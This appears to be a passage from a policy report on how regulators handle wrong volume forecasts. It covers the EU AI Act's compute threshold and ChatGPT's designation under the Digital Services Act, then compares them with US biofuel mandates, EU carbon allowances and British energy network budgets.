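The number of large models grew roughly as forecast, but the training compute of OpenAI's best-known model did not. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after the main training run. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to follow the earlier trend. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in March 2023, by five every year gives the same figure.

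Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 used less than a fifteenth of what the trend implied. But Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 as a whole, including experiments, because the company's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so the fall may have been temporary.

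With a threshold of 10^25, the forecast error probably made no difference. Even if GPT-5 had used half as much compute as GPT-4.5, it would have been at three times the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 might not have covered GPT-5, in which case the Commission would have had to designate OpenAI's flagship model individually. This is uncertain because the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 is only a factor of 1.6 below 10^26, and Epoch AI's estimates from test scores are typically off by more than that.

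GPT-5 also shows the risk of formulas that assume steady growth. If negotiators had agreed in December 2023 that the threshold would start at 10^25 and rise four- to fivefold every year, it would have reached 1.0 to 1.5 × 10^26 by August 2025, high enough to exclude GPT-5. By December 2026 it would be between 6.4 × 10^26 and 1.25 × 10^27, above the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, that of Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. Developers may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but a regulator would have had no public figures to show that its threshold still covered any model.

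A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run would have avoided this problem, but a single release would have raised it ninefold. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10^24. When xAI released Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would all have dropped below it. The threshold would have changed little afterwards, since Grok 4 was only slightly larger. Kumar and Manning expect such a rule to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year, with a range of 6 to 35, but the average doesn't show jumps like this one.

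Of these options, the fixed threshold did best at keeping the most prominent models covered, but it also covered many others. Its coverage of prominent models is a reason to leave the threshold unchanged for a while, though there is little sign that the Commission left it unchanged for this reason.

### The Commission's response

Governments were the first to press for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies. The French developer Mistral has two models on Epoch AI's list, with compute estimates of 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25. Both would fall below a threshold of 10^26, as would 21 of the other 23 models for which Epoch AI gives a figure.

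The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for providers to argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there. Bengio has long warned of catastrophic risks from AI, so people who wanted lighter rules weren't the only ones asking for an update.

The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. The duties for systemic-risk models had applied to new models since 2 August, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring them. This was a convenient time to change the threshold, because a provider that dropped below it would have lost little and the Commission had no open cases.

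By 9 April 2026, the European Commission hadn't committed to updating the compute threshold, although Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. An internal Commission note in February had listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note's top priority was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules, and it gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk.

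Meanwhile, the EU amended the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026 and which entered into force on 27 July. Mondaq lists its main changes, including later deadlines, a new prohibition and more powers for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The list doesn't include a new compute threshold, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

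This doesn't mean that lawmakers examined and approved the figure. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it had said a year earlier that it preferred to keep the subject out of the wider reform.

The same regulation did correct another forecast. The original Act assumed that technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would be ready in time for companies to follow them. They were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Lawmakers postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems such as applicant screeners, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they set fixed dates rather than tying the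 deadlines to the standards' release. Postponing the duties again if the standards are still late would require another law.

The EU changed several dates through its full legislative procedure but left the compute threshold the same, even though the Commission could change it by delegated act. Everyone could see the dates approaching, and without an amendment, companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with rules that had no finished standards. The compute threshold becomes outdated gradually, so no particular day forces a decision.

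Since enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No later act appears to have changed the threshold, so in December 2026 it is still 10^25 FLOP, three years after negotiators agreed on it. Because Parliament and the Council normally have at least three months to object, a change adopted in December would be unlikely to apply before March 2027.

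The harm from this delay is hard to judge. Providers of new models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP have had to meet duties that Erben and colleagues would spare them, and providers of older models in that range must prepare for the same duties by August 2027. The Commission also has more models to supervise than its unit can examine closely. The public has probably suffered little direct harm, since a threshold that covers too many models still covers the dangerous ones above it. It could suffer indirectly if the unit's 36 people spread their attention across dozens of harmless models and miss a problem in an important one.

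### ChatGPT's audience and the search engine question

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over six months. That is 2.7 times the Digital Services Act's threshold. The Commission confirmed it was assessing the service, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*.

The count itself caused no dispute. Even a twofold error, as in the Stripchat case, would have left ChatGPT with about 60 million users. The figure also covered only the search feature, so including people who used ChatGPT for other purposes could only have raised it.

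The threshold was difficult to apply to chatbots because it covers only online platforms and search engines, which lawmakers had defined before chatbots had a large audience. The definition quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* requires an online search engine to be an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format" in which they can find the information.

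The last phrase favours including ChatGPT, because it doesn't require a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) also argues this, and adds that the Commission put substance over form in an earlier decision against the social network X. The word "intermediary" is harder to apply, because a conventional search engine directs people to what others have published, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answer and may not search the web at all. *Searching for Answers* tries to solve this by treating the feedback that ChatGPT stores as hosted information, which seems a stretch. It is easier to argue that ChatGPT is an intermediary when it does search, because it then finds other people's pages and passes on their contents in a new form.

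In October the Commission had also said that a large AI model could come under the Act as part of another service it had already designated. That would apply to Grok, which is built into X, but not to a chatbot with its own website and app. In Stieffatre's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'*, an unnamed Commission source made the same distinction and compared ChatGPT to a search engine because it can direct users to websites.

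On 2 February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament that the European Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, five months after that target. It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web, among other things. The published explanation is a single paragraph, and as of early November the full decision was still marked as not yet available on the Commission's list of designated services.

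By then the audience had grown to 159.1 million, the average for the six months to March 2026, which Hajdari (2026) also reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. If OpenAI counted the same way both times, the audience grew by 32 percent. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

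### How much of the delay came from the category

The Commission took a little over ten months from OpenAI's report to the designation. The duties begin about four months after designation, as they do for every service. Comparing the ten months with the time taken for services that the Commission could classify more easily can help show how much of the delay the dispute caused.

Shein, an online marketplace that plainly fits the definition of a platform, reported its user numbers in February 2024, and the Commission designated it two months later. At that pace, the Commission would have designated ChatGPT in December 2025, and the duties would have begun in April 2026. By this comparison, the question of which category ChatGPT belonged to caused a delay of about eight months.

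WhatsApp is a less favourable comparison for the Commission. WKZO reported that WhatsApp's Channels feature, which lets people broadcast messages to followers, averaged 51.7 million EU users in the first half of 2025. The Commission designated it on 26 January 2026, almost seven months after that period ended. This case wasn't simple either, because the Commission had to separate Channels from private messaging, which the heavier duties don't cover. If seven months is normal for a service that combines several functions, the chatbot question added only about four months, since OpenAI's first reporting period had ended around the beginning of October.

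The Commission had time to prepare. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that they had examined the legal options for including ChatGPT under the DSA three years earlier. If the Commission had settled the definition while ChatGPT had fewer than 45 million users, it could have designated the service soon after the first report above that threshold.

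The delay had practical effects. OpenAI began showing advertisements to some European users of ChatGPT in August 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). A designated service must keep a public archive of its advertisements and assess critical new features in advance. If its duties had started in April, OpenAI would have needed the archive from the first day of advertising. Whether advertisements inside a chatbot count as a critical feature is debatable, but the Commission could at least have asked for an assessment.

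The cost of compliance also gives a company in OpenAI's position little reason to hurry a debate about definitions. Verfassungsblog quotes two estimates of what a large platform spends on compliance each year, $150 million and €260 million. At the higher figure, eight months of compliance would cost about €170 million, although OpenAI will have postponed some of this spending rather than avoided it.

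ChatGPT was still under some supervision in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-5 a few days after the AI Act's heavier duties began to apply to new models, and GPT-5 was probably above the compute threshold and therefore subject to them. For older models such as GPT-4o, OpenAI has until August 2027 to comply. But those duties mostly address advanced capabilities, whereas the Digital Services Act requires a service to assess its effects on elections, public debate and children. Slaughter and May point out that this assessment may be harder for a chatbot than for an older kind of service, because developers update their models often and OpenAI will have little guidance to follow.

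The next case should be quicker, because the Commission now has a precedent for treating a chatbot with web search as a search engine. A rival with 46 million users could still dispute its designation, but mainly over how its users were counted. Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, reported 46.6 million users. If that figure were 4 percent too high, Roblox would fall below the threshold.

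The designation, which depends on a user count under the Digital Services Act, also helps determine who enforces the AI Act. The July amendments make the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. This changes little for ChatGPT, because the AI Office generally also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying model. It matters more for a company that runs a popular service on someone else's model.

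### What happened without a decision

Under each law, some steps happened automatically. The table shows which steps needed a decision by the Commission and how long they took.

| | AI Act compute threshold | ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | A model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to need the heavier duties | OpenAI must publish its user numbers at least every six months |
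| Needed a decision | Changing the number | Classifying the service and designating it |
| Time taken | No change in three years | About ten months, plus four before the duties begin |
| Effect of waiting | The duties spread to more models | The heavier duties don't apply |

The automatic steps worked quickly in both cases. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and OpenAI's October report gave the Commission a figure that nobody seriously challenged. The delays came from decisions that required judgement, and more accurate measurement would not have shortened them.

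Waiting had opposite effects in the two cases, however. While the Commission considered the compute threshold, developers kept crossing it and taking on duties, which burdened them and the AI Office. Its delay over ChatGPT left more than 100 million people using a service without the protections the law provides for an audience that large. An understaffed regulator will often be late, so it is important that lawmakers decide which rules apply in the meantime.

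A law could make some duties begin four months after a company reports user numbers above the threshold, unless the regulator decides by then that the service belongs to another category. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to start in February 2026, 11 months earlier than it did. The early duties could be limited to the cheaper ones, such as a risk assessment and an archive of advertisements, to limit the harm if the regulator later decides against designation. The outside audit could wait until the classification is final.

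A compute threshold needs a different remedy, since the duties already apply. If the threshold expired after two years and the regulator was slow to replace it, the most advanced models could be left without any heavier duties. It would be safer to require the Commission to publish a decision every year on whether to keep the threshold, with its reasons and a count of the models above it. The Commission might still have kept 10^25 in 2025 and 2026, and it could have cited GPT-5 as a respectable argument for doing so. But developers would have known what to plan for, and outsiders could have checked the Commission's count against Epoch AI's.

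## How fuel, carbon and energy regulators correct wrong volume projections

Regulators of fuel, carbon emissions and energy networks have long based duties or budgets on projected volumes. In the United States, the Renewable Fuel Standard makes oil companies supply an amount of biofuel that depends on projected sales of petrol and diesel. The EU gives factories free carbon allowances according to their past output, and Britain's energy regulator approves network companies' spending five years ahead. All three have procedures for correcting the figures when actual volumes differ from those assumed.

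### A percentage that follows actual sales

Congress created the Renewable Fuel Standard in 2005 and expanded it in 2007. The law called for 4 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2006 and 36 billion in 2022, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Sinclair Wyoming Refining Company LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turns each national target into a percentage:

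percentage = required renewable fuel ÷ projected petrol and diesel

Each refiner or importer then multiplies the percentage by the petrol and diesel it actually produces or imports. Suppose the target is 20 billion gallons of renewable fuel and EPA projects petrol and diesel sales of 180 billion gallons, which makes the percentage 11.1. If sales are only 160 billion gallons, the companies together owe 17.8 billion gallons of renewable fuel. A refiner that planned to sell 9 billion gallons but sold 8 billion owes 889 million instead of 1 billion, without having to request the reduction.

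The percentage thus protects refiners from a wrong forecast of total sales, in the same way as the proportional complaints duty and the indexed quantities that Newell and Pizer studied. Biofuel producers bear the error, because their market is 2.2 billion gallons smaller than the target.

Refiners comply by handing in credits, each representing renewable fuel with the energy of one gallon of ethanol. A refiner can earn credits by blending biofuel or buy them from another company. It can use the previous year's credits to meet up to 20 percent of its obligation and, under certain conditions, carry a deficit into the next year. These options compensate for small errors in the projections, but they don't help if the fuel doesn't exist.

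### Projections of a fuel that nobody was producing

Cellulosic biofuel, made from plants such as switchgrass and from farm waste, had no commercial production in 2007. Congress nevertheless required 100 million gallons in 2010, 250 million in 2011 and 500 million in 2012. EPA must project each year's production based on an estimate from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. If the projection is below the legal target, EPA must reduce the requirement to the projected amount.

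The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013) compares these projections with what producers delivered. The figures are in millions of gallons.

| Year | Target in the law | EIA projection | EPA projection | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 6.9 | 8.7 | No figure at the time of the ruling |

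EPA had reduced the targets by at least 95 percent, but its projections were still too high. In 2011, a refiner with a tenth of the market owed about 660,000 gallons of cellulosic fuel, although none was available to buy that year.

The two agencies looked at the same plants, but EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at 25 percent of its capacity in its first year, while EPA relied on the start-up dates the owners gave. EPA also said it wanted its figure to promote growth in the industry. The American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, sued.

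In January 2013 the D.C. Circuit rejected the 2012 projection because EPA's method did not take "neutral aim at accuracy". The court allowed EPA to depart from EIA's estimate and to cautiously use information from plant owners, but not to deliberately accept a greater risk of overestimating than of underestimating.

The court's main concern was that EPA was putting pressure on the wrong companies. It summed up EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." The court had previously upheld demanding standards for engines because the industry that had to meet them could develop the technology, but refiners could do little to help cellulosic producers succeed.

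An AI law could create the same problem if it required every large developer to buy a set number of outside evaluations and there were too few qualified evaluators to do them. Developers would then face penalties for a shortage they couldn't fix.

Biofuel companies argued that the American Petroleum Institute had sued too late, since EPA had used the same method a year earlier. The court disagreed, holding that a forecasting method can look more arbitrary the longer an agency uses it, because the agency should learn from the results. It also rejected EPA's argument that refiners could carry a deficit forward, because a refiner that did so in 2010 would have found no cellulosic fuel in 2011 either.

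EPA later agreed to reconsider its 2013 cellulosic standard because of new information, and reduced it in May 2014, after the year it covered had ended. The law's cellulosic target for 2022 was 16 billion gallons, about 25 times the 0.63 billion that EPA expected to be available.

### Revising the 2020 standards after the year had ended

EPA set its 2020 standards in December 2019, a few months before the pandemic sharply reduced driving. The standards originally required 20.09 billion credits for all renewable fuel. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2022), a rule published that July, reduced the requirement to 17.13 billion, the amount the market had supplied.

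The calculation shows how much of the error the percentage had already corrected. In 2020 Americans used 123.11 billion gallons of petrol and 49.96 billion of diesel. These totals included 12.64 and 2.16 billion gallons of renewable fuel, which the formula leaves out:

(123.11 − 12.64) + (49.96 − 2.16) = 158.27 billion gallons

Dividing 17.13 billion credits by 158.27 billion gallons of fuel gives 10.82 percent, the revised standard that Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA issues final RVO, biointermediates rule and denies 69 SREs* reported. If EPA had kept the original standard of 11.56 percent, refiners would have owed about 18.3 billion credits. The fall in fuel sales would have automatically cut the original requirement by about 1.8 billion credits, but refiners would still have owed about 1.2 billion more than the market had supplied.

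Part of the gap arose because petrol use fell more than diesel use, and most ethanol goes into petrol. EPA had also expected to exempt many small refineries and had raised the percentage for everyone else to compensate. It then granted far fewer exemptions than projected, so the higher percentage applied to more fuel than planned.

Refiners could have covered the gap with saved credits, but they had already used many of them. EPA expected compliance for 2019 to reduce the stock of saved credits from 3.48 billion to 1.83 billion. Keeping the 2020 standards would have reduced it further, to the lowest level since EPA began tracking it in 2013. Companies hold very different amounts, so the agency worried that those without saved credits would be unable to comply.

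The correction came 18 months after the end of the year it applied to. Refiners originally had to show compliance by 31 March 2021, but EPA postponed the deadline until after the new rule. The revision couldn't change how much biofuel anyone had used in 2020, so it only determined who would pay for the shortfall.

EPA gave refiners relief by lowering the standard to actual use. Refiners that had already bought extra credits could sell them or use them for 2021, although EPA acknowledged that the credits might lose value. Biofuel producers lost the additional demand that the higher standard would have created in later years. EPA chose not to set the standard below actual use, a step that would have increased the stock of saved credits and weakened demand even more.

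Fuels Market News reported that the Iowa Renewable Fuels Association welcomed the higher figures for 2021 and 2022 but complained that reopening a final standard made every later standard uncertain. The objection is reasonable, because a producer deciding whether to build a plant has to consider that EPA may reduce the requirement after the plant is running. EPA replied that the pandemic was exceptional and that the courts hadn't recognised a right to any particular standard.

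Refiners sued over the rule for 2020 to 2022 because they considered the standards too high, while biofuel producers sued because they considered them too low. The D.C. Circuit rejected all the challenges in May 2024, although none of them contested the revised 2020 total. The court had already decided cases about the standards for every year from 2010 to 2019, and it later described EPA as "accustomed to challenges" in its decision on the 2023 to 2025 standards (D.C. Circuit, 2025).

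One of those cases led to a correction in the opposite direction. In 2017 the court ruled that EPA had unlawfully cut 500 million gallons from the 2016 requirement. EPA added 250 million gallons to the 2022 requirement and planned to add the other 250 million in 2023, so refiners began making up the missing fuel six years late.

### The latest waivers and exemptions

Cellulosic projections have become much more accurate now that EPA has an industry to observe. Most of the fuel is gas from sources such as landfills, and trucks and buses burn it in place of fossil gas. In 2023 EPA projected 1.38 billion cellulosic credits for 2025. In July 2025 it waived part of the 2024 requirement. It then reduced the 2025 requirement to 1.21 billion, about 12 percent less than projected, in *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program* (2026), published on 1 April.

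The law requires EPA to make such a reduction by 30 November of the preceding year. The 2025 waiver was 16 months late, but EPA could use almost complete data instead of a forecast. Refiners that still lack cellulosic credits can buy substitutes from EPA for $1.91 each. Each substitute covers only the cellulosic obligation, so refiners also need a credit from another advanced biofuel. EPA left the total requirement for 2025 unchanged because the market had generated 23.23 billion credits, more than the 22.33 billion required.

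The number of exempt refineries has been harder to predict than the amount of fuel. Small refineries can ask for an exemption at any time if the duty causes them disproportionate hardship. In the example with a target of 20 billion gallons, suppose EPA sets the percentage at 11.1 and later exempts refineries that sell 9 billion of the 180 billion gallons. The rest owe only 19 billion gallons of renewable fuel. If EPA had foreseen the exemptions, it could have divided the target by 171 billion and set the percentage at 11.7.

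Since 2020 EPA has included projected exemptions in the formula, but its policy on granting them has changed. In 2022 it denied all pending requests and projected no exemptions. In August and November 2025 it decided 191 requests and granted 154 in full or in part. It expects exemptions for 2023 to 2025 to cancel obligations to submit 2.89 billion credits. Other refiners could save the credits freed by these exemptions and use them in place of new biofuel in 2026 and 2027.

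EPA responded by adding 70 percent of the cancelled amount, about 2 billion credits, to the requirements for 2026 and 2027. It chose 70 percent because it judged that the market could manage a fall in saved credits of about 1 billion a year, having previously coped with a one-year fall of 0.94 billion. Biofuel producers generally wanted the full cancelled amount added back, while refiners generally argued that EPA had no authority to add any.

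Refiners without exemptions must therefore meet most of the obligation that EPA waived for others. EPA's forecast was wrong because the agency changed its own policy, so better data on fuel sales could not have prevented the error. EPA says it won't revise the 2026 and 2027 percentages if its latest projection of exemptions is wrong.

Refiners are still challenging EPA's decisions in court. On 7 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit overturned EPA's refusal to grant relief to several small refineries, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refining Companies Win Challenge to EPA Renewable Fuel Order* (2026). On 29 May a refiners' association asked a court to review the rule EPA had published in April.

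### Free carbon allowances in the EU

Under the EU's emissions trading system, power plants and factories must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Many factories receive some of their allowances free, in proportion to their past output, because governments fear these factories would otherwise lose business to countries without a carbon price. If a factory's output falls, it may receive more free allowances than it needs.

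The EU's emissions trading directive adjusts free allowances only if output changes by more than 15 percent, measured as a two-year rolling average (European Commission, 2019). The new amount applies from the year after those two (Better Regulation, *Article 5 Adjustments to free allocation due to activity level changes*). In April 2025, the Commission revised the regulation that contains the detailed rules through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/772* (2025).

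Suppose a factory receives 50,000 free allowances a year for a baseline output of 100,000 tonnes. It produces 90,000 tonnes in 2026 and 70,000 in 2027. The average is 80,000 tonnes, 20 percent below the baseline, so if the adjustment is proportional, the factory receives 40,000 allowances in 2028. Over 2026 and 2027, it received 20,000 more allowances than its output justified. If production recovers to 100,000 tonnes in 2028, it receives 10,000 too few that year.

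Smaller or shorter changes don't affect how many allowances a factory receives. If output falls by 25 percent in one of the two years and is normal in the other, the average falls by only 12.5 percent. This is within the 15 percent margin, so the factory keeps all its allowances and gains from the fall. If output rises by the same amount, the factory has to buy the extra allowances it needs. Because the EU limits the total number of allowances, these errors mainly affect who pays for emissions rather than how much factories emit.

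According to the recitals to the regulation, on EUR-Lex, the arrangements should prevent manipulation and avoid unnecessary paperwork. A two-year average makes it harder to copy the banks that shrink at the end of the year, but the 15 percent trigger creates another incentive to manipulate output. If the factory's average is 84,000 tonnes, it loses 16 percent of its free allowances, or 8,000 a year. If it produces another 4,000 tonnes over the two years, its average rises to 86,000 and it loses none. A more gradual adjustment would remove this incentive but require more frequent changes.

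### The reserve for surplus allowances

A wrong forecast can also leave the carbon market with too many allowances. The EU sets the total supply years ahead, and after the 2008 financial crisis, industry produced and emitted less than expected. By the end of 2013, companies held a surplus of about 2 billion allowances, which kept the carbon price low and gave them little reason to cut emissions.

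The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Under the rules as lawmakers revised them in 2023, the reserve takes in allowances that governments would otherwise have auctioned. The amount depends on the surplus:

- If the surplus is above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24 percent of it over a year.
- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, it takes in whatever exceeds 833 million.
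- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million allowances for auction.

The 1,096 million figure avoids a sudden jump because 24 percent of it is 263 million, the same as the difference between 1,096 and 833 million. With a surplus of 1.5 billion, the reserve would take in 360 million in the first year. If nothing else changed, it would take in about 274 million in the second year and 33 million in the third, leaving a surplus of 833 million.

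This correction is automatic but slow. The Commission measures the surplus at the end of December and adjusts the auctions from the following September to August, so the change takes effect 8 to 20 months after the measurement. Companies that need allowances pay more as supply tightens, and governments have fewer to sell. When the reserve holds more than 400 million allowances, the excess expires, so part of the original forecasting error becomes a permanent cut in permitted emissions. Poland asked the EU's highest court to annul the reserve, partly because of its effect on national energy choices, and lost in 2018.

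The carbon price rose strongly around the time the reserve started, but lawmakers were also tightening the overall limit on emissions, so the reserve's effect is hard to isolate. An advantage of the design is that nobody has to agree on why the forecast was wrong, because the rule responds the same way whether a recession, a mild winter or cheap solar power caused the surplus.

### Spending by British energy networks

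The companies that run Britain's electricity and gas networks have little or no competition, so the regulator, Ofgem, decides how much they can spend and recover from customers. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) covers electricity transmission and gas networks from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031. Nobody can predict exactly how many wind farms, factories and data centres will ask for a connection during those five years.

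Ofgem adjusts the companies' budgets through volume drivers and re-openers. Its *RIIO-2 Re-opener Applications 2025 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), which concerns the previous price control, describes volume drivers as automatic rules that fund new customer connections immediately. Where the uncertainty is too great for an automatic rule, Ofgem uses a re-opener and assesses the spending later. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations* (2025) keeps both for electricity transmission, with volume drivers for connecting power stations and large customers, and re-openers for work such as expanding the network and preparing for construction.

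Suppose a volume driver pays a company £50,000 for each megawatt it connects, and the company expects to connect 1,000 megawatts, which gives it a budget of £50 million. If customers ask for 1,500 megawatts, the budget rises to £75 million without a new decision. Customers pay for the additional volume through their bills.

The rule corrects for volume but not for the cost of each megawatt. If each megawatt actually costs £60,000, the work costs £90 million and the company is £15 million short. Depending on how Ofgem divides overspending, the company's investors may bear much of this loss. This gives them a reason to keep costs down, but also to object if they think the rate is too low. Companies can challenge Ofgem's price-control decisions before the Competition and Markets Authority.

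A re-opener can deal with unusual costs because Ofgem examines the work itself, but the company has to wait for a decision. Until then, it must either delay the work or risk spending money that Ofgem may not approve. Ofgem published its decisions on the 2025 applications in December 2025, less than four months before the end of the price control they fell under.

Much of the expected spending in the new period depends on later decisions. Ofgem approved about £28 billion at the start, after companies had proposed £33 billion. National Sustainability News' *Ofgem approves £28bn grid upgrade* put the likely total by 2031 at £90 billion, so the initial budget would cover less than a third. Ofgem handles the uncertain forecast differently here, by committing to the part it is fairly sure about and adding the rest as the need becomes clear, so customers don't pay in advance for projects that may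 never go ahead.

An AI regulator's budget could work the same way. If each unexpected service in the invented market had automatically brought in enough money for one inspector, the regulator could have started hiring without waiting for the next budget. It would still need something like a re-opener for work whose cost nobody can estimate beforehand, such as examining a new kind of AI agent.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

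Fuel, carbon and energy regulators mostly work with quantities that companies already measure. Refiners measure fuel in gallons, factories weigh their output, and network operators know the capacity of each connection. The EU's 15 percent trigger would make little sense for user numbers, since estimates of Stripchat's audience differed by a factor of about two.

Even with metering, some disputes over what to count remain. EPA counts renewable gas only if a vehicle burns it, but since 2025 producers have received credits before that happens. Companies withdrew 0.4 million credits in 2024 because the gas had gone to other uses, and 74.5 million in 2025. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if a company reported tokens before anyone knew whether a customer, an internal test or an automated agent had used them.

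Fuel and carbon regulators can also make up for many errors later. A gallon of biofuel that replaces petrol in 2022 does about as much for the climate as one replacing it in 2016 would have done, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. An AI company can likewise pay a supervision fee late or work through old complaints, but nobody can later reverse an election result or recover a stolen model.

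Credits and allowances are also interchangeable, so one refiner's surplus can cover another's shortage. But when an AI company tests its model more than the law requires, the extra tests provide no evidence about a competitor's model and may be of little use for the company's own next model. AI regulators therefore can't rely on saved-up compliance to make up for a bad forecast. The nearest equivalent would be spare capacity, such as evaluators whom the regulator pays to be available at short notice.

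Forecasting errors in established markets are also small compared with those in AI. Even in the pandemic, EPA reduced its total requirement by only 15 percent, whereas an AI service can attract ten times the users its developer expected. The early cellulosic industry is a closer match, because regulators had to predict the output of a technology that had barely reached commercial production. EPA's cellulosic projections became reasonably accurate only once it had years of production data, and it still had to correct the 2025 figure after the year had ended.
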